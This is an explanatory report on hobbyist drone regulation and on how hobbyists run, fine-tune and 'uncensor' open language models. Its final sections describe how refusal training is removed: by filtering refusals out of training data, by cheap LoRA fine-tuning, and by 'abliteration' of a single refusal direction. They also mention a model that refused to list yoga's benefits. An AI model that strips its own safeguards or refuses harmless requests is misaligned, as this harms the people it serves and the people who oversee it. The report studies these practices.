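The controls made drones more expensive, but probably only moderately. Ukrainian companies kept buying Chinese parts through intermediaries even though some Western parts were available, so the surcharge was presumably smaller than the price gap between the two. Yakovenko's 60% is therefore a rough ceiling for what the controls added to the price of a drone, and the true figure is likely well below it. Even a 10% increase means that an army with a fixed budget can buy about 9% fewer drones. Competition between the two armies for the same parts may also have caused some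 of the increase.

Delays matter more in this war than in most markets, because a motor or receiver that arrives two months late may go into a drone that no longer works at the front if its radio frequency has been jammed. Large manufacturers can protect themselves by holding stocks and using several suppliers. A basement workshop that spends donations as they arrive can't, so the controls probably reduced the number of small builders more than the number of drones. The rules posed little risk to hobbyists elsewhere, because their motors and radios were below the thresholds and their purpose was legal.

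The controls made thermal cameras harder to obtain, but drones with locally made parts became easier to improve. Artur Savchii, an analyst at the Serpens Center in Kyiv, told Kullab that Ukrainian companies can redesign domestic components within days, while a change can take months to pass through a foreign supply chain.

China's controls helped create a rival industry, but they were only one cause. Ukrainian manufacturers also had a huge guaranteed customer, a need for rapid changes and, from 2026, European money that favoured local parts. Without the restrictions, they would still have wanted some domestic production, but boards at twice the Chinese price would have been hard to justify. Fear of a complete cut-off probably persuaded more buyers than the actual delays did.

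This industry competes with China's in assembly and electronics, but much less in materials. Ukraine now imports magnets instead of motors, and battery cells instead of batteries. China could still stop those supplies, but they would be harder to control as drone parts because the same magnets and cells are also used in power tools and electric bicycles.

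## Registration, Remote ID, geofencing and import limits for hobby drones

China's export rules barely affect hobbyists abroad, but the United States regulates its own hobbyists directly. It has required hobby pilots to register since 2015. It later required most drones to broadcast their identity, and in December 2025 it stopped approving new foreign models. DJI built flight limits into its drones and then relaxed them.

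| Control | Who has to act | Home-built drones |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The owner | Same rule as for a bought drone |
| Remote ID | Manufacturers and pilots | Add a transmitter or stay at an approved flying site |
| Geofencing | DJI, by its own choice | No limits unless the builder sets some |
| Import limits | Importers and sellers | Legal to build, but new foreign parts may be unavailable |

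### Registration

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened an online register for hobby pilots on 21 December 2015. Anyone flying an aircraft weighing between 250 grams and 25 kilograms had to pay $5 and mark the aircraft with a registration number. Within weeks the register had more than 181,000 entries, according to HSToday's *FAA*. The FAA registered people rather than aircraft, so the owner of a dozen home-built drones needed only one number.

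The Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA), the main association of American model flyers, objected that its members had flown safely for decades and already marked their aircraft. The FAA replied that many new drone owners had no aviation experience. It wanted to teach them the rules and trace drones after accidents.

Hobbyists also argued that the registration rule was illegal, because in 2012 Congress had barred the FAA from making new rules for model aircraft flown within a club's safety guidelines. One hobbyist, John Taylor, sued. The FAA argued that the law had always required owners to register every aircraft, and that it was only starting to enforce this for models. In *Taylor v. Huerta*, a federal appeals court disagreed and struck down the rule for hobbyists in May 2017. Congress restored it that December in a defence law and repealed the 2012 protection in 2018.

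The FAA had counted 1.66 million hobbyist registrations by the end of 2025, but most had lapsed. Its *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) lists 371,334 recreational registrations in November 2025. The agency's published totals were once far higher, and when they fell by more than half, sUAS News (2021) accused it of having reported them dishonestly. Many early registrations had expired in December 2020, which probably explains much of the fall.

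None of these figures shows how many people fly without registering. The FAA estimates that Americans flew about 1.6 million hobby drones in 2025, but it bases this on a survey of registered pilots, which excludes anyone who never registered.

Recreational pilots must also pass an online safety test, even if their drones are too light to register. DroneXL (2022) reported that only 220,891 people had a certificate, while estimates put the number of hobby drones in the millions. By November 2025, there were 1.23 million certificates, more than three times the number of recreational registrations. Certificates never expire, so many belong to people who have given up flying, and other holders fly only lightweight drones. Some of the remaining holders are presumably flying without registering.

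There is better evidence that many hobbyists follow rules when they have to ask permission. DroneXL (2026) reports that the FAA's automated system for flights in controlled airspace, mostly near airports, processed 688,716 authorizations between January and November 2025. Recreational pilots made 27% of the requests, or about 187,000.

The weight limit also changed what people flew. In 2019 DJI released the Mavic Mini, a 249-gram camera drone, and many FPV builders now choose parts that keep a drone under 250 grams. This displacement from regulated to unregulated drones is probably welcome, since a lighter drone does less damage when it hits someone.

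### Remote ID

Remote ID, which the FAA calls a "digital license plate", is meant to identify drones in flight, when a registration number on the drone is of little use to a police officer below. The drone repeatedly transmits a short message by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth that a nearby phone or other receiver can pick up. According to GAO's *Drones* (2024), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, the message contains an identifier, the time, and the drone's position, height and speed. It also gives the pilot's current position if the manufacturer built Remote ID into the drone, or the take-off point if the drone uses an add-on module.

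Hobbyists can comply with the Remote ID rule by buying a drone with Remote ID built in, attaching a module, or flying without it at an FAA-recognized site. The rule does not apply to drones under 250 grams flown only for recreation. Hobbyists who build their own drones do not have to design a built-in system, and they can move one module between all their aircraft. But they must be able to see a drone carrying a module throughout the flight, which rules out the long-distance flights that some hobby radios make possible.

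The FAA proposed in 2019 that drones should also report their positions over the internet. Model flyers objected to the cost and said many flying fields had no mobile signal. The AMA also opposed a one-year limit on applications for exempt sites, after which the number of sites could only shrink. The FAA dropped both provisions from the final rule in January 2021. GAO notes that the agency admitted it had not foreseen many of the difficulties with the internet connection.

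The exemption for flying sites suits traditional model flyers much better than drone pilots. In the FAA's 2025 survey, people who flew only model aircraft averaged 143 flights a year, 120 of them at flying sites, while those who flew only drones averaged 26, three of them at flying sites. The United States had 2,655 exempt sites by the end of 2025, but they are of little use to a drone pilot who wants to film a lake or race through a wood.

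RaceDayQuads, a shop that sells FPV parts, challenged the Remote ID rule in court, arguing that it amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant. The FAA answered that pilots fly in public view and that the broadcast does not contain a name. The same appeals court that had sided with Taylor upheld the rule in July 2022. Hobbyists still have some reason for concern, because a stranger with a phone can use the broadcast to find a pilot alone in a field.

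Pilots had to comply with Remote ID by 16 September 2023, but many could not, and the FAA delayed enforcement until 16 March 2024. GAO found that the local, state and tribal law enforcement agencies it contacted knew little about Remote ID and had received no guidance on using it. An officer who picked up a drone's identifier could not look up the owner directly and had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who also handled matters such as drug smuggling by air. The agents typically replied within 48 hours, by which time the drone would have landed. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked said going through the agents would significantly delay their response.

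This was partly an old problem, since an earlier GAO report had found that some police forces did not know what to do about unsafe drone flights or what to tell the FAA. The FAA and the Department of Homeland Security were building software to give police direct access, but neither had a timetable. Fox News' *Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection tool* later reported that local police still could not search the register themselves. At least in its first year, the rule burdened hobbyists but gave police little of the promised benefit.

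It is unclear from registration data whether Remote ID drove people out of the hobby. New recreational registrations fell from an average of 6,053 a month in 2023 to 5,810 in 2024 and 4,782 in 2025. The decline coincided with the start of enforcement in 2024, but the drop that year was only 4%. Many people had also taken up drones during the pandemic, and the FAA thinks the market may be returning to its earlier size. Expired and cancelled registrations peaked in 2023, before enforcement started. However, registrations last three years, so a pilot who registered in 2023 and quit over Remote ID in 2024 might not disappear from the register until 2026.

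### Geofencing

DJI began adding no-fly zones to its drones in 2013, though no American law required them. Each drone compared its satellite position with a stored map. In the most sensitive zones, such as those around major airports, its motors would not start, and an approaching drone would stop at the boundary. In less sensitive zones, the pilot could unlock the drone through a verified account, and elsewhere the app only showed a warning.

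On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced most of its geofencing barriers in the United States with warnings based on FAA maps, which a pilot can dismiss. It had already made a similar change in much of Europe. DJI said the change returned responsibility for the flight to the pilot, in line with the FAA's own approach, and that Remote ID now gave the authorities a way to find offenders. The old system had caused trouble for legitimate users, including emergency services that had to unlock a drone before flying it. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticized the decision and said there was substantial evidence that automatic geofencing had made aviation safer.

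The figures on drone sightings cannot settle the argument. The FAA received 411 reports of drones near airports in the first three months of 2025, about a quarter more than the 327 in the same months of 2024. Nearly all of the 2025 period came after the change, but it also came just after public alarm about mysterious lights over New Jersey, when many people were watching the sky and some reported ordinary aeroplanes as drones. The reports come from pilots and members of the public, and most do not identify the drone's maker, so some of the aircraft may never have had DJI's limits.

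Geofencing had not prevented incidents before the change, either. There were already more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports. On 9 January 2025, four days before DJI's announcement, one of its drones struck a firefighting plane over Los Angeles. DJI said the timing was a coincidence. Geofencing probably did stop some careless beginners, who are the least likely to know where an airport's restricted airspace begins.

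A home-built drone running Betaflight has no manufacturer's map of restricted areas. ArduPilot offers a geofence, but the user draws it, usually to stop the aircraft from flying away. Russell's proposal to make manufacturers install geofencing would therefore not cover home-built drones unless it also applied to the makers of flight controllers, and even then users could replace the firmware on many controllers.

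### Import limits

Almost every device that emits radio waves needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell it in the United States. On 22 December 2025 the FCC added foreign-made drones and their "critical components" to its Covered List, which bars them from new approvals. The components include flight controllers, cameras, radio links, motors and batteries. Earlier entries mostly named particular companies, but this one is based on where a drone is made, so it also covers drones from France or Taiwan.

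In January the FCC (2026) said that models it had already approved could stay on sale and that owners could keep flying their drones. The listing covers a component only if its maker designed it mainly for drones, so it does not cover a general-purpose camera. Products that did not need approval before the listing still do not need it, which leaves out most generic batteries and probably many bare motors.

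FCC rules usually restrict a home builder's parts more than the finished drone. The FCC has long allowed people to build up to five radio devices for their own use without approval, if they do not use a kit. But a new video transmitter or control receiver made abroad for drones generally needs an approval it can no longer get, and the FCC says people generally may not operate an unapproved drone or component bought overseas.

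American factories cannot yet replace the drones restricted by import limits. A drone assembled in the United States can qualify as domestic if American parts make up at least 65% of its component costs. Autonomy Global's *10 Things You Were Afraid to Ask*, by two telecommunications lawyers, puts most manufacturers at no more than 20–30%. Motors, batteries and remote controllers are the main obstacles to reaching the threshold.

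This exemption for domestic drones and another for models vetted by the Pentagon were due to end on 1 January 2027, but in July the FCC (2026) extended both to 1 January 2028. Companies can also apply for individual approval if they commit to moving production to the United States. An FCC (2026) notice lists about fifteen companies that had won approval by 21 July. Most make drones for work such as crop spraying, inspection or policing, and none is a well-known supplier of FPV parts. A small Shenzhen factory that sells $30 flight controllers is unlikely to move production to the United States to get approval.

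The toy exemption that the FCC (2026) announced on 15 June also doesn't help FPV pilots, including beginners. A toy drone may weigh at most 150 grams and fly for no more than ten minutes, up to 100 metres from the pilot. It may not have a camera, attachment points for tiny FPV cameras, live video or brushless motors, the efficient type that nearly all serious FPV drones use.

On 17 July the FCC proposed banning further imports and sales of already approved equipment from nine companies. According to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026), people could still legally fly equipment they already owned. Four days later the FCC proposed a similar ban on foreign drones that it considers military-grade, including those with thermal cameras, laser scanners or the ability to fly in swarms. Popa (2026) reported in *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* that this would cover DJI models the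 agency had previously cleared.

DJI called the proposal a "total reversal", according to TechRadar's *DJI slams a 'total reversal' from the FCC*. The description is fair, since the FCC told owners and shops in January that the listing did not affect approved models. The FCC says it always had the power to go further and that national security gives it strong reasons to do so. DJI had already sued over the original listing in February. The law firm Wiley said in late October, in its alert *Covered List Roundup*, that permanent rules for previously approved equipment were still pending.

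The effect on prices is hard to isolate because new tariffs raised the cost of Chinese goods in 2025, and customs officers had been holding up some DJI shipments since 2024. In May 2025, months before the listing, DJI launched its Mavic 4 Pro without an official American release. In its July fact sheet, the FCC credits its policy with more than $4 billion of investment in American drone companies and related businesses, but gives no figures on what hobbyists pay or whether shops have stock.

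The import limits will probably hurt quality before they raise prices. Shops can keep importing an approved flight controller, but its maker cannot replace it with a faster model. Hobbyists in other countries will get newer hardware than Americans can buy, and the gap will grow each year if no domestic supplier appears. Steptoe, another law firm, notes that the FCC is allowing software updates for approved drones until at least January 2029, so owners will not lose security fixes.

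### Accountability and denial

Registration and Remote ID make ordinary pilots accountable because those pilots want to keep flying legally and have something to lose if the FAA fines them. Someone planning an attack has no reason to register or to switch on a transmitter. In recent domestic plots, police usually stopped such people through investigation rather than through a drone's registration number.

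Remote ID could still help indirectly against an attacker. Justice Department officials told GAO that it might let the FBI separate drones with a known operator from unregistered ones that could have a criminal purpose. If ten of the eleven drones near a stadium identified themselves, officers could concentrate on the eleventh. But this depends on nearly all harmless pilots complying. If half of them left their transmitters off, police could infer very little from a missing signal. Police also need receivers in the right places and officers who can act against a suspicious drone while it is in the air. The SAFER SKIES Act now lets state and local police take counter-drone measures, and in July 2026 the FCC issued guidance on how they can do so.

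Geofencing and import limits are closer to denial, since they try to prevent a flight or a purchase. Geofencing worked best against pilots' mistakes. In 2017, during Islamic State's bombing campaign, DJI added large no-fly zones in Iraq and Syria, but companies were already selling modifications that removed the limits. Import limits leave about 1.6 million hobby drones in American hands, and a single drone is enough for an attack, wherever it was built. The limits make more sense against another danger the government cited, that foreign drones could send sensitive data abroad.

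### China's real-name registration

China has gone further towards linking every drone to a person. In 2017 it began requiring owners to register drones of 250 grams or more under their real names, and since January 2024 the requirement has applied to civil drones of any weight. Choosing a 249-gram model therefore no longer exempts a Chinese buyer from registration. The number of drones registered with the aviation authority rose from about 1.3 million at the end of 2023 to about 2.2 million a year later, though some of the increase must come from growing sales.

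Under a Chinese national standard that took effect in May 2026, a new drone cannot be activated or flown until its owner registers it. A companion standard specifies the identification data the drone must transmit. Penalties have also risen, and under a law in force since January 2026, police can detain someone for up to 15 days for a serious illegal flight. In the United States, a new drone will fly without being registered, and the FAA will probably not contact its owner unless something goes wrong.

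The activation lock depends on the manufacturer's software, so a drone built from parts and open firmware may not have one. China's rules also treat an FPV drone as a model aircraft if a pilot steers it by hand throughout the flight and it cannot hold its height or position automatically. Sports authorities help set the rules for model aircraft. This category includes basic racing drones but not store-bought camera drones, so China's rules are strictest for the drones that are easiest to fly.

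## How hobbyists made language models run and change at home

Drone builders could start with parts from ordinary shops, but language-model hobbyists needed a company to train a model first. Meta trained the largest version of its LLaMA language model, with 65 billion parameters, for about three weeks on 2,048 data-centre processors, which no hobby group could have afforded. In February 2023 it offered the weights to researchers for non-commercial use and decided on each application individually, but about a week later anyone could download them.

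### The leak of LLaMA

On Friday 3 March, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that the model was soon available through several torrents, which let people send pieces of a file directly to one another. One person asked Meta to add a torrent link to its page on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

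Meta did not deny the leak and said its approach still balanced responsibility and openness, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now in "the worst place of all", because the general public still had little access to it but any malicious person who looked for it could get it.

On 20 March 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a repository that helped people download the LLaMA weights (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the notice to llama-dl and every copy of it, 403 repositories in all. The owner filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not cover the material. GitHub then restored llama-dl, and Meta apparently took no further legal action, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*.

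American law lets a host restore material after a counter-notice unless the complainant sues within two to three weeks. To keep llama-dl offline, Meta would probably have had to persuade a court that a company can copyright numbers that a computer calculated. Courts have still not settled this question, and Lambert notes in *Open Language Models* (2026) that many open model licences remain untested. Even a victory would have come too late to stop the weights from spreading, because the torrents did not depend on GitHub and people had been copying the weights for 17 days before Meta sent its notice.

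In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (US Senate, 2023). They called the leak predictable and complained that LLaMA would write a message asking for money while posing as someone's son, which ChatGPT refused to do. VentureBeat reported that Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science. In July, Meta released Llama 2, whose weights most companies could use commercially.

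Without the leak, the hobby would therefore probably have started about four months later. Hobbyists had also been adapting Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, since August 2022. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that after Stable Diffusion's release, developers outside the twenty largest increased their share of open-model downloads from 20% to over 50%.

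### Running a model on an ordinary computer

A week after the leak, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that could run LLaMA on a MacBook. Most AI software at the time was written for computers with Nvidia graphics cards and depended on many other programs. Gerganov had written a similar program for a speech-recognition model as a side project, and he reused much of its code. Within days, another programmer ran the smallest LLaMA model on a Raspberry Pi, a hobby computer the size of a bank card, though it took about ten seconds to produce each word or part of a word.

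llama.cpp could do this because it stored the weights at 4 bits. A single set of 16 values would be far too crude for a whole model, so the program divides the weights into blocks of 32 and gives each block its own scale factor, which stretches or shrinks the 16 values to fit the weights in that block. With a 16-bit scale factor, a block takes 32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. A 7-billion-parameter model then needs about 3.9 GB instead of 3.5 GB, but its answers are much better than they would be with a single scale.

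The project's file format changed several times in its first months, and some changes made older downloads unusable. In August 2023 the developers introduced GGUF, which keeps the weights, the vocabulary and the settings in one file and allows new features to be added. One volunteer could now compress a model, and thousands of others could use the result without knowing how to compress it themselves. Tom Jobbins, who posted as TheBloke, converted thousands of models before he stopped in early 2024.

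Users of llama.cpp still had to choose a file and type in settings. In mid-2023, Jeffrey Morgan and Michael Chiang released Ollama, which replaced these steps with a single command that downloads a model and starts a chat. Ollama is a start-up rather than a hobby project. Its founders had earlier made an interface for Docker, a system for packaging software. Ollama packaged models in a similar way and relied on llama.cpp for the calculations.

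This convenience seems to matter a lot to people who build on open models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) examined 1,643 applications that use models without refusals. Ollama appeared in the documentation of 43% of them, while only 14% mentioned a direct download from Hugging Face, the largest site for open models.

### Changing a model cheaply

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, so the computer has to store both the weights and the corrections to them. Solaiman and colleagues put the memory needed to fully fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B at 3.25 TB, four times as much as loading the model at 16 bits. At the same ratio, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 56 GB, more than any gaming graphics card has.

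Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft had published a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in 2021. A language model consists mostly of large tables of weights, or matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W as it is, trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W:

new W = W + B × A

In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, a typical matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as the full matrix. The model has 32 layers, so someone who applies LoRA to two matrices in each layer trains 64 × 65,536 = 4,194,304 numbers, about 0.06% of the model. At 16 bits these fit in a file of about 8 MB, which is much easier to share than another 14 GB model. But two thin matrices can express only simple changes to W, so LoRA is better at changing a model's style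 than at teaching it a large new subject.

In May 2023, researchers at the University of Washington combined LoRA with quantization in a method called QLoRA. They could fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on one 48 GB graphics card by keeping the original weights at 4 bits while training the small matrices.

Fine-tuning also requires examples. The original LLaMA continued whatever text it received, so it often did not answer questions. On 13 March 2023 Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that they had trained for less than $600 on 52,000 instructions and answers written by one of OpenAI's models. They soon took down their public demonstration, in part because it gave false answers, but other people already had the data and code. The programmer Eric Wang used that data and code with LoRA to make a similar model in a few hours on one gaming card. Volunteers then wrote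 their own examples. More than 13,000 people contributed to OpenAssistant, a collection of about 161,000 messages in 35 languages that its organizers published in April.

Model merging needs neither examples nor training. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) describes it as averaging the parameters of several parent models. If a parameter is 0.2 in one of two parents and 0.4 in the other, an equal merge sets it to 0.3. This usually works only if the parents come from the same base model, because otherwise parameters in the same position can have unrelated functions.

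In 2022, university and company researchers showed that an average of several fine-tuned models could outperform each of them. In 2023 the programmer Charles Goddard wrote mergekit, which let hobbyists merge models on an ordinary computer by editing a short text file. Hobbyists also tried methods that researchers had not, such as stacking layers from two 70-billion-parameter models to make one with about 120 billion. But merging attracted more attention than use. In a sample of the most popular models, Longpre and colleagues found that merged models made up 3.8% of downloads in 2023 and 1.3% in 2025.

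Hobbyists wrote the most important program for running models at home, but took the main methods for changing them from universities and companies. Drone hobbyists had similarly written firmware for sensors and chips made by others.

### Who does the work, and how many models descend from others

Few people do all of these jobs. A company trains a base model, one person fine-tunes it, and another compresses the result. Academics do some of the testing. Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, began as a student project at Berkeley. Users get recommendations largely from each other, for example on the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, where people discuss which model to run on a computer with a given amount of memory.

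People who compress and repackage models now play a major role in distributing them. Longpre and colleagues found that three accounts, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, received over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Hobbyists do only part of this work. The first two accounts belong to makers of software for running models, while mlx-community has about 4,000 members who convert models for Apple computers, according to 10a Labs.

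Hugging Face lets uploaders record which model they started from, so researchers can draw family trees of models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) does this for 1.86 million models. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were quantized copies and five were fine-tunes, and only two of the fine-tunes had descendants. Some other families extended for nearly 40 generations. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) counts about 3 million parent–child links in a snapshot of the same size. Both studies miss any model whose uploader did not record its parent.

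Most of these models have few users. Longpre and colleagues left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than half of the site's 1.88 million models but only 2.4% of all downloads. Von Hippel's finding that most user inventions hardly spread seems to hold even when sharing takes only a few minutes. Unlike those inventions, though, a popular model can reach a very large number of people without further work from its maker.

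The family trees also show that licences can change as models are modified and shared. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 cases in which one model descended from another and found that the licence had changed in 15% of them, or about 48,000, usually to looser terms. Google's licence for its earlier Gemma models, for example, forbids sexual chatbots and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same terms. When a descendant of Gemma had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain neither condition. Some uploaders may have just picked a familiar licence from a menu, but later users still don't see Gemma's restrictions.

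Documentation also got worse. A derivative model's description was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivative models had automatically generated descriptions. Someone choosing a model several generations down may have little idea how earlier owners changed it.

Almost all of this activity depends on one website, Hugging Face. It had more than 18 million users and 3 million models in September 2026, when Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open, as Taha (2026) reported in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*.

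### From Llama to Qwen

Hobbyists later switched from Meta's models to others. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models, their downloads and the new models people made from them.

| | Meta's Llama | Alibaba's Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new derivatives in 2024 | 44% (August, its peak) | 1% (January) |
| Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | 11% | 69% |
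| Total downloads, September 2025 | 323.7 million | 325.4 million |
| Total downloads, March 2026 | 476.0 million | 942.1 million |

Qwen's 69% share may be unusually high because Alibaba released a new generation of Qwen that month, but Qwen had held at least 40% since May 2025. The count of derivatives excludes files that someone only repackaged for home use, so the figures mostly reflect people who changed a model in some way. Downloads are a weaker measure because automatic software tests can fetch the same small model repeatedly.

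Model size explains much of Qwen's success. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its smallest version had 109 billion parameters, which take about 55 GB even at 4 bits each. Alibaba's Qwen3 came out the same month in sizes starting at 0.6 billion. By February 2026, six Qwen3 models of 8 billion parameters or less had as many monthly downloads as all models from six rival developers combined. Qwen's usual licence is also simpler. Lambert notes that it is generally Apache 2.0, while Meta requires people who build on Llama 4 to put "Llama" in the new model's name.

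Qwen trails other open models among people who rent access to a large model instead of running one themselves. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosted models, DeepSeek and Xiaomi had the largest shares of open-model use in January 2026. Meta had dropped out of the top ten, a year after holding 37%.

The size of China's overall lead also depends on what researchers count. Lambert and Brand counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese language models and 723 million of American ones by March 2026. Longpre and colleagues included image and speech models and counted unaffiliated users separately. They found that China had 17.1% of downloads and the United States 15.8% in the year to August 2025. Either way, a hobbyist who lost access to American models could switch to Chinese ones, as many already have.

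### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open models are a few months behind the best closed ones, but estimates vary with the test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a public closed model first matched each open model's score on a combined index. Epoch AI averaged the lag on its own capabilities index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated it from the length of the tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a more general judgement.

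| What was compared | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Index average, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| General judgement | 6–18 months | Interconnects |

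The gap between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that the shorter estimates understate how far open models lag. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, but not on private ones. The lag varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6–7 months for hacking. Closed developers may also have reached the same level earlier with models they had not released.

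These comparisons all cover the largest open models, which hardly anyone can run at home. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model in Raschka's comparison, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so its weights would take 550 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI from a year or less earlier, which is a more useful finding for hobbyists.

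### Wider access and new behaviour

Hobbyists contributed little to the high scores of the best open models. Companies trained Ergo and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led the open models in Raschka's comparison. Fine-tuning and merging can improve a model at a particular task, but neither has produced a model that rivals the leading closed ones across all tasks.

Hobbyists did much more to lower the cost of using a model once it was public. In Longpre and colleagues' sample of popular models, quantized models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Without llama.cpp, companies that sell computers or phones would probably have written something similar, since they gain from models that run on their products. But it might have come later, and each company would have had reason to support only its own hardware.

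Hobbyists' other large contribution was to add behaviour the original developers did not offer. Some removed refusals, and others trained models to play characters in long stories. *State of AI* (2026), a study of use on OpenRouter, reports that open models sometimes do better than closed ones at roleplay. A company with hundreds of millions of customers has little reason to make dozens of versions for small groups, but a hobbyist may need only a few hours and an 8 MB file to make one.

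This freedom can be valuable for small languages. In northern New Zealand, a broadcaster is developing speech models for te reo Māori, although Mozilla sees almost no commercial market for the language. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. In East Africa, farmers can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a network connection, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. Mozilla campaigns for open AI and so picks good examples, and these developers are not hobbyists in the usual sense, but their work shows what people can do with models they can own and change. Hobbyists mostly work in English. Laufer and colleagues found that fine-tuned models usually list fewer languages than the models they were built from and tend to shift towards English.

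Solaiman and colleagues point out that running a model at home also lets users keep sensitive data on their own machines. A doctor, for example, could summarize patients' notes without sending them to a company. The researchers add that nobody can change or withdraw the model these users rely on. But the developer cannot see what users ask the model to do, and cannot cut off someone who misuses it.

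## Uncensored language models and the people who make, copy and use them

Once a model runs on a user's own computer, the developer's main remaining protection against misuse is the model's refusal training. Hobbyists began undoing this training within months of the LLaMA leak. They now publish hundreds of altered models a month, and a few accounts make most of the compressed copies that run on home computers.

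### From filtered training data to edited weights

The earliest open language models did not need to be uncensored, because nobody had trained them to refuse anything. GPT-J, released in 2021, and the original LLaMA continued whatever text they were given. Hobbyists later taught such models to converse by training them on answers from ChatGPT. Some of those answers were refusals, so the new models learned to refuse too.

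In 2023 the programmer Eric Hartford deleted the refusals from a dataset of training conversations and trained a model on the rest. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 161 training datasets without refusals. Some of the people who made these datasets had searched for stock phrases such as "As an AI language model, I cannot" and removed the conversations that contained them.

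Companies trained their own chat models, such as Llama 2, to refuse some requests, and hobbyists had to remove this behavior with further training, which was also cheap. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that used LoRA to remove most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200.

A simpler method came from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. While a model processes text, its internal activity at each step is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the activity that harmful and harmless requests produced in 13 open chat models. In each model they found one direction in this space on which refusal largely depended. The model answered most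 harmful requests when they blocked this direction, and they could make the block permanent by editing the weights, with no further training. Adding the direction instead made models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

Later work complicates this finding. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 11 sets of refusals and found a different direction for each, although safety refusals resembled one another. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes research in which a model's internal activity marked a request as harmful even when the model answered it. Hobbyists could still remove most refusals with one direction, and they named the method "abliteration", a blend of "ablate" and "obliterate".

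Arditi and colleagues concluded that open chat models had no defence against this kind of editing, and hoped the result would inform decisions about releasing them. They thought the consequences were modest for the chat assistants of 2024, but expected the consequences to grow if models could act more independently.

### Who alters models and who copies them

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a study by the security company 10a Labs, covers uploads to Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched for keywords and reviewed everything published by 15 prolific accounts. It used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results and exclude the 30% that were classed as irrelevant. That left 3,471 originals (models whose refusals someone had deliberately removed), 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 collections of training data.

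The originals and the copies mostly come from different people. At least 1,055 accounts published originals and at least 1,011 published copies, but only 24% of the first group did both. Most makers of originals (61%) published a single model. Three accounts produced 52% of the copies. One of them describes itself as part of the largest account's team, so these copies came from two groups. The largest account takes public requests through a system with about 3,000 discussions. The second-largest has since disappeared from Hugging Face.

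Some redistributors have no particular interest in uncensored models. The third of these accounts had converted more than 26,000 models, of which 364 were uncensored. Demand is very uneven. Originals had 2.4 copies on average, but one maker's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while everyone else's averaged fewer than two.

Most of the inventors in de Jong and colleagues' surveys never packaged their work for strangers. With uncensored language models, volunteers package other people's models, so a maker who uploads one model and loses interest can still reach many users. The copies also survive if the original disappears. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they identified on at least one of five other hosting sites, mostly the Chinese sites OpenCSG and ModelScope.

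Companies use the same supply chain. Venice.ai, which sells access to many AI models, commissioned an uncensored model from the creator of the popular Dolphin family. Hobbyists then made 73 repackaged versions of it. heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) describes a start-up that earns money from altered models, which help security teams but also create new risks of misuse.

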